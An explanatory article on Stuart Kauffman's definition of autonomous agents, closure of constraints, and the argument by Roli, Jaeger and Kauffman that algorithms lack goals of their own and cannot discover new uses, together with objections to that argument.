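# Stuart Kauffman's autonomous agent and the argument that AI systems lack agency

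## What did Kauffman mean by an autonomous agent?

The American theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman defined an autonomous agent as a physical system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle. In a work cycle, a step that releases energy spontaneously is linked to a step that has to be driven, and the system then returns to its starting state and can repeat the process. A bacterium meets both conditions, while a steam engine performs work cycles but does not reproduce.

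Kauffman worked out his definition of an autonomous agent in the 1990s and published it in his book *Investigations* (2000). Computer scientists use the word "agent" far more broadly, for anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. That includes thermostats as well as language models that write and run code. Kauffman, Andrea Roli and Johannes Jaeger connected the two meanings in 2022, when they argued that no algorithm can be an agent or reach general intelligence. Their argument grew out of Kauffman's earlier work, but it needs premises that are not in his 2000 definition.

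Kauffman started from a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. Most people would say that it is going to get food, without meaning that it is conscious. Yet the bacterium is only a collection of molecules, so in *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003) Kauffman asks what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf in an environment. He recalls opening a notebook on such matters in December 1994 in *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* (2001), a book chapter published online. He then took up the question in the third of seven lectures in *Investigations* (1996), a Santa Fe Institute working paper.

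In the book's third chapter, *Autonomous Agents*, Kauffman describes searching for weeks for a set of properties that looked promising, and he calls the result tentative. He did not derive it from anything more basic. He also holds that definitions are neither true nor false, only useful or useless. A counterexample therefore cannot refute his definition, but it can show that the definition misses some of the things he wanted it to pick out.

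### Work cycles and constraints

Kauffman explains a work cycle by adding a handle to the idealised heat engine of the French engineer Sadi Carnot. The engine has a cylinder of gas, closed by a piston, between a hot body and a cold one. The handle lets a person slide the cylinder back and forth between them.

At the start the gas is hot and compressed. The operator slides the cylinder against the hot body, and the gas expands and pushes the piston out while incoming heat keeps it hot. Partway through, the operator moves the cylinder clear of both bodies, and the gas keeps expanding but now cools. Next the operator slides the cylinder against the cold body and pushes the piston back in. Squeezing a gas warms it, but the cold body carries the heat away, so this push takes less work than the expansion delivered. For the last part of the push, the operator moves the cylinder clear of both bodies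 again, and the gas heats up to its original temperature so the cycle can repeat.

The cycle links a spontaneous process, the expansion, to one that has to be driven, the recompression. The handle puts the steps in the right order, as gears and rods do in a real engine. Kauffman contrasts this cycle with a cannonball that knocks over a beam, which trips a lever, which tosses a ball. That contraption also does work, but somebody has to reload and reset it before it can do more.

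He then turns to work. The textbook definition, force acting through a distance, gives a number but leaves out the arrangement that lets the work happen. Kauffman prefers a phrase from Peter Atkins's book on the second law of thermodynamics: work is the constrained release of energy. Hot gas loose in a room spreads out, while the same gas behind a piston pushes in one direction. The cylinder and piston are constraints, meaning structures that channel a process without changing on that process's time scale. Work needs constraints, and building them usually takes work, as making the cylinder and fitting the piston did. The exceptions matter in *Propagating Organization*, the fourth chapter of *Investigations*. For example, fatty molecules in water form a membrane on their own, although a living cell spends energy making the molecules.

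Inside a cell, each half of this circle sustains the other. The membrane changes how readily the molecules dissolved in it react. The cell also does work to link amino acids into an enzyme, which speeds up one of several reactions the same molecules could undergo. A product of that reaction may open a channel in the membrane and let in ions, which set off further building. This continues until the cell has made a rough copy of itself. Kauffman thought that physics, chemistry and biology all lacked a theory of this kind of organisation. He credited Kant with noticing it, and the later argument about goals starts from that remark.

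### A chemical example

Kauffman's 2003 paper includes a design for the simplest autonomous agent he could imagine. He did not intend the chemistry to be realistic in detail.

The reproducing part is a strand of DNA six units long, called a hexamer. Two three-unit strands, called trimers, line up along it, and the hexamer acts as an enzyme that joins them. The joined strand has the same sequence as the original, so the hexamer has copied itself. The German chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made such a system work in 1986. It is not an autonomous agent, because it only runs toward equilibrium. Given plenty of trimers, it makes hexamers until it reaches that point, then stops. *Autonomous Agents* rules out a self-copying protein fragment made by Reza Ghadiri for the same reason.

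Kauffman therefore adds an engine powered by pyrophosphate, a molecule of two linked phosphates that releases energy when it splits. He couples this splitting to the joining of the trimers, so the energy pushes the copying past its equilibrium. An enzyme alone could not do this, because it speeds up the approach to equilibrium without shifting it.

The size of such a push depends exponentially on the energy supplied. The equilibrium ratio of products to starting materials is proportional to exp(−ΔG/RT), where ΔG is the free-energy change of the reaction, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Kauffman gives no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. At 298 K, about room temperature, RT is 2.48 kJ/mol. If the coupled reaction supplies 20 kJ/mol, it multiplies the ratio by exp(20/2.48), or about 3,200. Half as much energy would multiply it by only about 57.

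The push lasts only while there is pyrophosphate to split, so Kauffman uses light to restore the supply. An electron absorbs a photon and jumps to a higher energy, and as it falls back, the energy it releases joins the two phosphates again. One of the trimers catalyzes this step.

Feedback controls the timing of the reactions. Free phosphate makes the hexamer a better enzyme, so copying starts slowly and speeds up as phosphate accumulates. Pyrophosphate blocks the catalyst that rebuilds it, so rebuilding starts only after the pyrophosphate has run down. These two controls play the role of the gears in Carnot's engine. The work cycle is the steady circulation of phosphate as it splits and rejoins. The system takes in trimers and light and produces extra hexamers. Run in reverse, it would consume its own hexamers and could give off light, so Kauffman called the reversed version a flashlight.

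Kauffman and four colleagues, Andrew Daley, Andrew Girvin, Peter Wills and Daniel Yamins, simulated the design with NASA funding. They wrote equations for the concentration of each chemical, with thirteen adjustable constants, and assumed a well-stirred vessel with a constant supply of trimers and light and constant removal of hexamer. According to Kauffman's final report to NASA, *Autonomous Agents*, the full system reproduced faster than the hexamer and trimers alone, so natural selection would favour it. For some values of the constants, the pyrophosphate level rose and fell in a regular rhythm, much as the gas in an engine expands and contracts. Efficiency improved when the group mutated the constants slightly and selected the more efficient variants.

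This shows that the design is consistent and breaks no law of thermodynamics, but not that suitable molecules exist. The couplings that make the system work, such as a three-unit strand of DNA that harnesses light, were assumptions. The model also had nothing to hold the ingredients together. In a dilute solution the reactions would be very slow, so Kauffman expected that a working version would need a membrane or a surface.

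In 2003 chemists had self-copying molecules and molecular motors, but nobody had combined them in one system, according to Kauffman (2003) in *The Adjacent Possible*. It is hard to tell whether anyone has done so since, because few chemists test their systems against his definition. Artificial chemical systems can now copy themselves, swim along a gradient or hold a steady internal state, but none of these abilities is enough to meet it. A replicator with an outside energy supply would also have to show a repeating cycle that pushes copying beyond equilibrium. Some of the later work is theoretical. *The origin of autonomous agents by natural selection*, for instance, proposes that agents could have arisen on the early Earth from oil droplets that grew by absorbing fatty material and split when shaken. Natural selection would have begun once the droplets had some form of heredity.

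### Mules, viruses and the need to reproduce

Kauffman says that all free-living cells and organisms meet his definition. In the November 2003 interview he allowed for "weird special cases" but did not name any. In *Comments to "Investigations" by Stuart Kauffman*, a set of informal notes, the complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson points out that worker ants are alive but do not reproduce. Treating the colony as the real organism could account for the ants, but not for mules, which are sterile and belong to no colony.

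If the definition is supposed to capture the ability to act on one's own behalf, the mule is a counterexample. A mule walking towards hay is acting on its own behalf as plainly as a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A defender of the definition might reply that the mule's cells divide and perform work cycles, so the animal consists of autonomous agents even if it is not one itself. Kauffman's 1996 lectures do allow for agents made of agents. But the definition would still exclude the whole animal, which is what acts when the mule walks towards the hay.

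Viruses are less of a problem for Kauffman's definition. A virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism and performs no work cycle, and inside a cell it relies on the host's machinery to copy it. It therefore fails his test, which he can accept because his claim is about free-living things. But Gershenson points out that maize can no longer reproduce without human help and that nearly everything alive depends on the sun, so how autonomous a system looks depends on where the observer draws its boundary.

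The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had already given an account of life that didn't require reproduction. They based it on autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a system continually makes and repairs its own parts and boundary, as even a sterile animal like a mule does. Kauffman seems to have required reproduction as well because of how he understood "on its own behalf". He suggests in *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* that the phrase has a roughly Darwinian meaning, since bacteria that find sugar are more likely to survive and so to be selected. Reproduction also suited his larger aim, a theory of how whole biospheres build themselves, because selection requires things that multiply. These are better reasons to include reproduction in a theory of evolution than in a definition of acting, since food is good for a sterile animal too.

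Dropping the requirement that an agent reproduce, however, can make it unclear which system is the agent. *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (2011), by the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath, adapts a model from earlier work by Garrett and recasts the autonomous agent as a "self-referential heat engine", which uses its work to enlarge its own energy source. Let ΔG be the usable energy available across the system's boundary. The engine takes in energy at a rate a = αΔG, where α measures how easily it can draw on the source. It turns a fraction ε of the intake into work, w = εa, and all of that work goes into the source, so that dΔG/dt = w. Then da/dt = αεa, so the intake grows exponentially although nothing has copied itself. The same equations can describe one organism, an ecosystem or the whole biosphere. Herrmann-Pillath wanted that generality, but it leaves open which of these is the agent,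 whereas reproduction at least points to a unit, the thing that makes more of its kind.

The definition may also be too broad. The DNA system in its stirred vessel reproduces and performs a work cycle, but it does nothing that resembles going to get food. In a 2013 chapter quoted by Solving for Pattern's *Stuart Kauffman on is/ought, knowing/acting* (2015), Kauffman recalls that he and Philip Clayton added two conditions in 2006. The system must have a boundary, and it must be able to make at least one distinction, such as food or not food, and act on it. Bacteria meet both conditions, but the original DNA system does not, because it has no boundary and senses nothing outside itself.

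### From fact to value

Kauffman wanted his definition to explain how value arises in a physical world. He argues that once an autonomous agent exists, a molecule that reaches it can be good or bad for it. In *A Physics of Semantics?*, the fifth chapter of *Investigations*, he calls this "yuck" or "yum". The obvious objection is David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

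Kauffman's position on Hume changed over time. In the book he wrote that autonomous agents bring the rudiments of value into the universe, but that these are not enough to cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Three years later he wrote that the definition of an autonomous agent does cross the gap, by definition, because anyone who grants that a system acts on its own behalf has already found a place for value among the facts. He asked whether this move was legitimate, and answered with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that people talk about different matters in different "language games" that do not reduce to one another. On this view, the definition states the minimum physical conditions under which it becomes natural to talk of acting and valuing. By 2013, in the passage that Solving for Pattern reproduces, he was blaming Hume for picturing a mind that knows its world and forgetting the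 agent that acts in it. He argued that whatever acts can act well or badly, and that this introduces "ought".

The blog Atheist Ethicist (2008) objected that Kauffman could not get even "function" out of physics, because a thing's function depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Atoms have no interests, so he would still have to explain where interests come from. Kauffman can answer that the interests belong to the organism itself, but this assumes that a reproducing system with a work cycle has interests, which is the point in dispute. He came close to admitting this in *A Physics of Semantics?*, where he concedes that he began by describing the bacterium as acting on its own behalf and ended by ascribing purposes to things that act on their own behalf. He calls this a circle, though a useful one, and likens it to Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration.

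The comparison supports only the claim that sugar is good for a bacterium in the sense that it helps the bacterium survive and multiply. It does not follow that anyone ought to supply the sugar, or that the bacterium's survival matters to anyone else. Hume's point was about conclusions of that sort, and Kauffman's earlier, more cautious view was right. *Evolution to Autonomy* observes that the gap between fact and value is still widely accepted, and that no standard approach to evolutionary ethics has won general agreement on how to close it.

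### Agents that people might build

Kauffman thought that people could build autonomous agents. In *Investigations*, he predicted that chemists would be constructing them within a few years. In November 2003 he estimated that it would take 10, 15 or 20 years and expected it to happen by combining biology and nanotechnology. In his summary of the book, which the physicist Paul Davies (2002) circulated under the title *Investigations*, he looked forward to "self-reproducing chemical robots able to build things". He thought that such systems might well count as new forms of life.

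Kauffman did not tie the definition to the materials of known life. He wrote in *Autonomous Agents* that a reproducing system with a work cycle need not contain DNA, RNA or protein, and he wondered whether it had to be made of molecules. He asked whether galaxies, or patterns of light that copy themselves inside a laser, might qualify, and said he did not know. Software is a harder case. Gershenson gave the example of Tierra, a computer world in which short programs copy themselves and compete, and complained that a definition based on measurable work cycles excludes such programs. The computer running them uses energy but does not reproduce, and the programs do not run its power supply. A machine that both reproduced and ran its own power supply would meet the definition of 2000, regardless of who built it.

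## How did the definition lead to the claim that AI systems have no goals?

Kauffman's 2000 definition leaves room for artificial agents. The claim that AI systems have no goals rests on a further idea, the Kantian whole, which Kauffman took from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). A Kantian whole is an organised being whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. A heart, for example, helps to keep a body alive and could not exist without it. A crystal is not a Kantian whole, because its atoms could exist outside it.

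### A ring of nine peptides

Kauffman's simplest example, in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022), is a set of nine peptides (short chains of amino acids), which he credits to Gonen Ashkenasy. Each peptide binds two fragments of the next one and joins them. Peptide 1 makes a copy of peptide 2, peptide 2 makes a copy of peptide 3, and so on until peptide 9 makes a copy of peptide 1. No peptide catalyzes its own formation, but the set as a whole reproduces as long as someone supplies the fragments.

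Kauffman uses the ring to define "function" without circularity. The function of a part is whichever of its effects help sustain the whole. Peptide 1's function is to join the fragments of peptide 2, because the ring would stop without that. It also jiggles the water around it, but this is a side effect. Likewise, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make heart sounds. This definition partly answers the blogger who objected that a thing's function depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Once an observer has picked out the ring, experiments can show which effects keep it going. But a function is much less than a goal, and few people would say that the ring is trying to do anything.

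By Kauffman's 2000 standard, the ring does not seem to be an autonomous agent either. He says that joining two fragments takes work, but a catalyst cannot supply the energy for it, so the energy has to come from the ingredients. Nothing in his description resets an engine. The ring would run towards equilibrium and stop, like the self-copying protein fragment he had ruled out earlier. A Kantian whole therefore need not be an autonomous agent. Sets like this ring have nevertheless become central to his ideas. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* (2025) proposes that life began with such sets of small molecules, which merged with peptide and RNA sets to form a larger Kantian whole.

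### Closure of constraints

The phrase "by means of the whole" is vague. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) tried to make it precise using the idea of a constraint, a structure that channels a process without being changed by it. Blood vessels, for example, carry oxygen close to every cell. Without them, the oxygen would only diffuse. The vessels keep their shape while the oxygen travels, although they grow and decay over longer periods.

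Many constraints do not depend on the process they channel. A ball rolling down a ramp, for example, does not help build the ramp. Inside a cell, however, one constraint often helps produce another. An enzyme constrains a chemical reaction, and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, constrain the process that makes the enzyme. Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed when every member depends directly on at least one other member and helps produce at least one other. They also require that the set not split into two separate closed sets.

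In Kauffman's example, constraint A channels energy into work that builds constraint B, B into work that builds constraint C, and C into work that builds A. Suppose a fourth constraint, D, also helps to build A, but none of these three helps to build D. Then D belongs to the system's surroundings, even though the system may need it.

Closure extends the idea of a work cycle. A system with closure uses some of its work to build and repair the constraints that make the work possible, whereas somebody else had to make the cylinder and piston of Carnot's engine. Montévil and Mossio credit Kauffman with this extension and combine it with the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's earlier account of organisms as systems that produce their own causes.

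A cycle of materials is not enough for closure. Water evaporates, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but the clouds and rivers do not act as constraints on one another. Closure also does not mean isolation, since a cell still needs food and a suitable environment.

These conditions do not require reproduction, so a sterile mule meets them, although Kauffman's definition excludes it. They do not require carbon or cells either, but Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, thought it highly unlikely that closure occurs outside biology. Ordinary computers certainly lack it. Montévil and Mossio point out that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

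### From self-maintenance to goals

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) uses closure to explain how a physical system could come to have goals. A system with closure continually makes and repairs its own parts, which Maturana and Varela called autopoiesis. It also has some power to determine itself, because its organisation at any moment results partly from its earlier organisation.

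Such a system can repair itself, but it also needs control over its boundary to adjust to its surroundings. A cell makes its own membrane, and by regulating what happens there it can respond to conditions outside. Roli and colleagues say that it can then perceive its environment and select from a repertoire of actions. The selection depends partly on the cell's internal organisation, and the cell has to evaluate "what's good or bad for me". They place the transition "from matter to mattering" at this point. None of this requires consciousness or a nervous system, and they think bacteria do it.

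The steps resemble the boundary and the ability to make distinctions that Kauffman and Clayton added in 2006, but the basic requirements have changed. The minimal agent of 2022 still has to reproduce, and it must also determine itself and do work that rebuilds its own constraints. A machine that built copies of itself but never repaired itself could meet the older definition but not the newer one.

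The last step, from selecting an action to something mattering, has the same weakness as Kauffman's "yuck" and "yum". Closure explains why sugar helps a bacterium to persist, but calling persistence the bacterium's goal is a further decision about how to use the word "goal". That decision is reasonable because it gives a standard of success that does not depend on an observer's wishes, such as one by which a bacterium that swims into poison has done badly. But a goal in this sense need not involve wanting, as people usually understand it.

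### The argument against AI agents

The textbook definition of an AI agent covers organisms too, as Roli and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves open what happens between sensing and acting. In practice an algorithm does that part, and they think that this rules out agency. Their argument comes to this:

1. Only a system that produces itself and regulates its own boundary has goals of its own.
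2. An algorithm's inputs fix its outputs, so nothing it does originates in its own organisation.
3. People set an algorithm's aims.
4. An AI agent therefore has no goals of its own, and is not really an agent.

Kauffman's 2000 definition contains none of the three premises. The words "of its own" limit the conclusion. A chess program plainly works towards checkmate, and the conclusion is compatible with that. It implies only that checkmate doesn't matter to the program.

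Jaeger (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He argues that an organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and that it has this goal because it lasts only by rebuilding itself, not because anyone gave it the goal. Staying alive also takes behaviour that suits the surroundings, so organisms need some way of anticipating the effects of their actions. In a bacterium, a simple evolved mechanism for swimming towards nutrients is enough.

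Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, and even some autonomy in choosing among tasks, but he holds that the purposes always come from outside. A language model completes text because its designers chose that task, along with the data and the measure of success. He cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition of a software agent as a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation. The definition describes how people use the phrase but doesn't establish what a program could do.

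His paper also argues that living things depend on their bodies in a way that software does not depend on hardware. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only if they fold correctly, which depends on the chemical state of the whole cell. Unlike an algorithm, the cell has to keep spending energy to hold itself together. Users can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting its performance. Dormant bacterial spores are a partial exception, since they can survive for years with almost no metabolism.

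The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein reach a similar conclusion from the history of their field. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), they argue that when a machine seems to act, its agency comes from the people who made it. They ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded. In their view, an agent acts on its surroundings for its own benefit and can fail. They count cells as minimal agents, but not viruses, which need a host cell to do anything, or ecosystems, which contain agents but are not agents themselves.

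Soto and Sonnenschein also hold that agency is inseparable from the materials of life. They reason that an organism's functions depend on its particular molecules, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough. Kauffman had deliberately avoided this view in 2000, when he allowed for agents without DNA, RNA or protein. Closure of constraints does not require the view either. The main support for it is that agency occurs in nature only in living things, which is little evidence of what other materials could do. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude only that machine agency is unlikely.

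### Trained weights as an internal history

The premise that inputs fix outputs is the easiest to attack, because a language model's output depends on more than the current prompt. The output can be written as f(x, θ, m), where x is the prompt, θ is the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), and m is whatever the system has stored from earlier work. Two models with different weights can answer the same prompt differently. Roli and colleagues say that algorithms have no actions arising from the "historicity of internal organization". Critics reply that this phrase is an elaborate name for memory, and that AI systems have a lot of memory.

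If a defender also counts the training data and all earlier prompts as inputs, then a bacterium's genes and past surroundings should count as its inputs, and it becomes unclear what the bacterium itself contributes. Appealing to chance would not help, because Roli and colleagues also deny agency to programs with random steps. In the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger said that an agent causes its own behaviour and could in theory have done otherwise. He did not explain how an observer could show that this is true of a bacterium but false of a program.

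The better reply is that an organism has a different kind of history, because its past activity built the organism that is now acting. Jaeger's 2023 paper makes this point by contrasting a program, whose instructions and computing environment stay fixed, with an organism, which constructs its own constraints. In the interview, he said that organisms make up their rules as they go along.

A trained model fits neither description neatly. Its weights count as constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, because they channel each computation and are unchanged by it. In some kinds of training, the model's outputs help determine how the weights change, so its past activity shapes what it becomes. But the model falls well short of keeping itself in existence, because its activity does not maintain the weights or make the chips that store them.

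This answers the critics only by appealing to self-production. If self-production is what matters, the claim about inputs and outputs adds nothing. Otherwise, trained weights and stored memory seem to be an adequate internal history.

### Evolution as the source of an organism's aims

Organisms did not choose their basic aims either. Bacteria swim towards sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants. If a language model's aims don't count because they came from outside it, a bacterium's ought not to count either. Soto and Sonnenschein quote the philosopher Lenny Moss on a related view, which he associates with Daniel Dennett, that adaptive agency lies in natural selection and not in the organism. They consider this view part of a wrong turn in twentieth-century biology and want biologists to attribute agency to organisms again.

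Jaeger argued in 2026 that agency had to come before natural selection, because selection would have had nothing to work on unless a simple cell could already do something unexpected. On this view, the earliest agency must have arisen by chemical self-organisation. The argument is doubtful, because selection needs only heritable differences that affect survival or copying. Copying errors can produce such differences in molecules that do nothing resembling action.

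He gave a stronger answer in the same Brain Inspired conversation, saying that the drive to continue comes with self-construction, while evolution fits the organism's behaviour to its environment. On this view, evolution gave bacteria their taste for sugar, but the taste serves a need that any bacterium has because it must keep rebuilding itself. A language model has no comparable need that its training target serves.

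That difference is real, but it does not cover everything organisms aim at. Some animals die for their offspring or relatives. Jaeger mentions such cases in a footnote and explains most of them by the benefit to kin. But such an aim does not help the animal maintain itself, so evolution must have supplied the aim itself and not just a means of staying alive.

Domestic animals are a harder case for the premise about outside aims. People bred and trained sheepdogs to herd, yet a sheepdog working a flock still seems to have a goal of its own, as much as a wolf does when it hunts. If so, an aim that people deliberately chose can still be fully the dog's own. The defender can answer that the dog is a living, self-producing system. That may be right, but the argument then again depends entirely on self-production.

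### Does a goal require self-production?

The argument therefore depends on its first premise, that only self-producing systems have goals of their own. One objection is that a program might host such a system. Jaeger accepts that cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, can contain patterns that produce themselves, and that other formal systems allow operations to rewrite the program's rules. But he replies that present AI systems do not work this way, and that a simulated organism would still not make the hardware it runs on.

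Dependence on something external cannot be the whole problem, since Montévil and Mossio say that every closed system relies on external constraints. The defender has to insist that self-production be physical, meaning that a system must do thermodynamic work to stay in existence. This fits Kauffman's original definition. The definition then excludes simulated organisms, however lifelike their organisation, without any further discovery about what programs can do.

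Jaeger defended the requirement in 2026 by saying that if a thing does not have to work to stay in existence, nothing can be good or bad for it. A computer has only the values that people programmed into it. His argument is a good reason to think that self-producing systems have at least one goal, but a weaker reason to think that nothing else can have any. People pursue many goals that do nothing to keep them alive, such as proving a theorem, and some pursue goals that kill them. A defender can say that only living things ever come to have such goals, but that needs a separate argument, because the goals do not serve survival.

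Roli and colleagues consider the related worry that nobody could tell by observation whether a system was an agent or a good imitation. They recall Douglas Hofstadter's example of a dot of red light at the Exploratorium, a museum in San Francisco. The dot slipped away, seemingly on purpose, whenever a visitor tried to touch it, but a simple feedback mechanism controlled it. Roli and colleagues deny that they are likewise mistaking a mechanism for an agent when they call organisms agents. They say closure accounts for self-maintenance and repair as well as behaviour that looks purposeful, so it explains more than the view of organisms as evolved input-output devices does. This is a reason to use closure in biology, but it does not show that a system without self-repair has no goals.

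People who accept most of the biology also disagree about agency. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) agree that organisms generate their own norms, while users and designers assign a thermostat's norms. But they warn against treating agency as a basic property that comes with life, because that doesn't explain how agency could have emerged gradually.

They distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which Roli and colleagues do not separate. In their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. It has agency when it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts its interactions with its surroundings accordingly. They add that internal purpose alone is not enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

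Jaeger does not rule out such a machine either. He agreed with the host of Brain Inspired that he was not opposed to the idea of a device with its own judgement, but was convinced it was very far off. He said it would need hardware that maintains and manufactures itself, and he saw nobody actively working on that. In 2023 he had predicted that if general intelligence is ever created artificially, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

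## Why do Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman say an algorithm cannot find new uses for things?

Roli and colleagues built a second argument on their claim that algorithms have no goals. It concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer an agent, given its goals and abilities. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door keeps people out. People also find affordances that nobody planned. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. Roli and colleagues think that organisms can improvise like this and that algorithms cannot. Their argument runs as follows:

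1. What an object can be used for depends on the goals and abilities of whoever is using it, and these keep changing.
2. Nobody can therefore list all of an object's uses in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within a fixed ontology, the set of objects, properties and relations that it can represent.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that its ontology does not already contain.
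5. General intelligence requires finding such uses.
6. No Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any algorithm, can therefore have general intelligence.

Their main example is an engine block. It can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. No one can infer that it will crack a coconut from knowing that it makes a good paperweight. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses "indefinite", meaning unknowable in advance but not necessarily infinite.

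A planning program could deduce that the block can crack coconuts if it already had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. But then, they say, the use was in the program's ontology from the start. They compare programs to a world of Lego bricks, whose shapes determine the vast number of ways they can fit together. If someone adds sticky tape and a knife, nobody can say in advance what the parts are. In their view, generalising from examples does not help either, because someone who concludes from many black ravens that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black".

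### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues consider whether their argument also applies to robots, which can run into things that their programmers never thought of. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Throwing them at the wall does not work, and the only tool available is an engine block that the robot uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that hardness and sharpness are relevant to opening coconuts and that moving the block to the left is not.

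The solution may also take several steps. Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *What is consciousness?*, describe a robot that turns the block by 40 degrees, tips it, picks up a coconut and drives it against a corner, stopping before it destroys the nut. The early steps give no sign of progress, so the robot cannot improve gradually, as a four-legged robot can when it learns to walk faster, and has to rely on luck.

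How much luck the robot needs depends on how much information it already has. Suppose the solution takes five steps with 20 possible actions at each, and only one sequence works. A robot choosing at random would need 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts on average, which would take about six years at one a minute. If it had enough information to narrow each step to two plausible actions, it would need an average of 2⁵, or 32, attempts, which would take about half an hour.

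Roli and colleagues would reply that a robot with such knowledge has not discovered anything, because the use was already implicit in its program. But a person who tries the corner of the block also relies on knowing that hard edges break shells, so by that reasoning the person has not discovered anything either.

Without such knowledge, the example shows only that random search is slow. Kauffman and Roli concede that a robot can find a series of new uses, though "rarely" and over a very long time. Kauffman also accepts that new uses can arise by accident in evolution. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, he describes his favourite case, the swim bladder, to an interviewer. Water got into the lungs of some lungfish, and the balance of air and water then allowed the fish to sense whether it would float or sink. Nobody could have deduced this use from breathing, he says, but it evolved anyway.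 A robot that discovered the coconut trick by accident would have found a new use in much the same way.

### The objections that the authors expected

One of the four objections Roli and colleagues discuss is that deep-learning programs find patterns nobody told them to look for, and might add new symbols to their ontologies to represent them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman answer that designers still fix the ontology indirectly, by choosing the variables in the data and the measure of success. Without that guidance, a program would treat every accidental regularity as meaningful and learn nothing.

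Another objection is that programs surprise people, as chess programs often do. Roli and colleagues reply that a move can be surprising simply because the opponent cannot calculate that far. People can find out what some programs will do only by running them, but the output still follows from the programs' rules.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are more sympathetic to the objection that future machines may work differently. They limit their conclusion to systems equivalent to Turing machines and suggest that it might not apply to robots made from living cells.

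The last objection is that nobody could tell a good imitation of agency from real agency. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's appeal to closure does not help their argument about uses, because that argument concerns what machines can do, and a robot can be seen to crack the coconut whether or not it is an agent.

### Unpredictable or unprestatable

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, distinguish outcomes nobody can predict from possibilities that are unprestatable, meaning that nobody can list them beforehand. The roll of a die is unpredictable, but anyone can list the six results. They argue that the evolution of the biosphere is unprestatable because the range of possibilities itself changes in ways nobody can foresee. They hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable.

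It is easy to accept that AI systems are unpredictable. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* points out that language models often give varying outputs even under conditions that are supposed to be deterministic. The second half of the claim is less secure, because in principle anyone can list all the texts that a language model could produce up to a given length. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, texts of 100 characters. But the same list includes every human poem of that length written in those characters, and Roli, Succi and Kauffman count human art among their main examples of the unprestatable.

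Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reasonably answer that a list of strings is not a list of poems, because a poem has a meaning and a new style can change what readers look for. But readers can also find new meanings in a text that a machine wrote, so the three need another reason to treat human and machine writing differently, such as the claim that the machine has no goals and means nothing by its words.

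### Does "no complete list" imply "not computable"?

The original argument has a similar gap between its second and fourth steps. Listing every use in advance is a different task from finding a use when somebody needs it. Nobody can list every sentence that will ever be useful, yet people and programs write useful sentences all the time. If the lack of a complete list stopped algorithms from finding new uses, it would stop people too.

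The point about lists suggests at most that for every algorithm there is some use it will never find. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that people can find uses no algorithm can find. The weaker claim could be true even if every use people discover could have been found by some algorithm. There is probably also some use that each person will never find.

General intelligence does not require finding every use either. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) makes a similar point about Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that nobody can model the human brain accurately enough to build a general intelligence. He replies that people are imperfect too, so a machine could match them without a perfect model. He adds that the failure of all known kinds of model would not rule out other kinds.

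Kauffman and Roli go much further and argue that set theory does not apply to uses, because nobody can list them all. Two sets are identical if they have the same members, but without complete lists nobody can check whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. They also infer that nobody can build numbers, equations or the rest of mathematics from uses. Even if they are right, mathematicians can define numbers without referring to uses, and a program can suggest one use at a time without having the set of all uses.

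The argument then depends on the claim that algorithms work by deduction. A computer does run this way, since each step follows from its rules and its current state. But a program can still learn things it could not have deduced from its earlier information. When a robot's camera records a coconut splitting on a corner, the robot gains information that nothing in its memory implied. Its processor follows rules when it stores that information, much as a person's neurons follow the laws of chemistry.

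### Is a language model's ontology fixed?

The planning program in the example works with objects and properties that somebody typed in. A language model also has a fixed vocabulary, but it consists of words and word fragments that can be combined much as letters are in English, so it hardly limits what the model can express. For example, a user can invent a word, explain it and ask the model to use it in a sentence.

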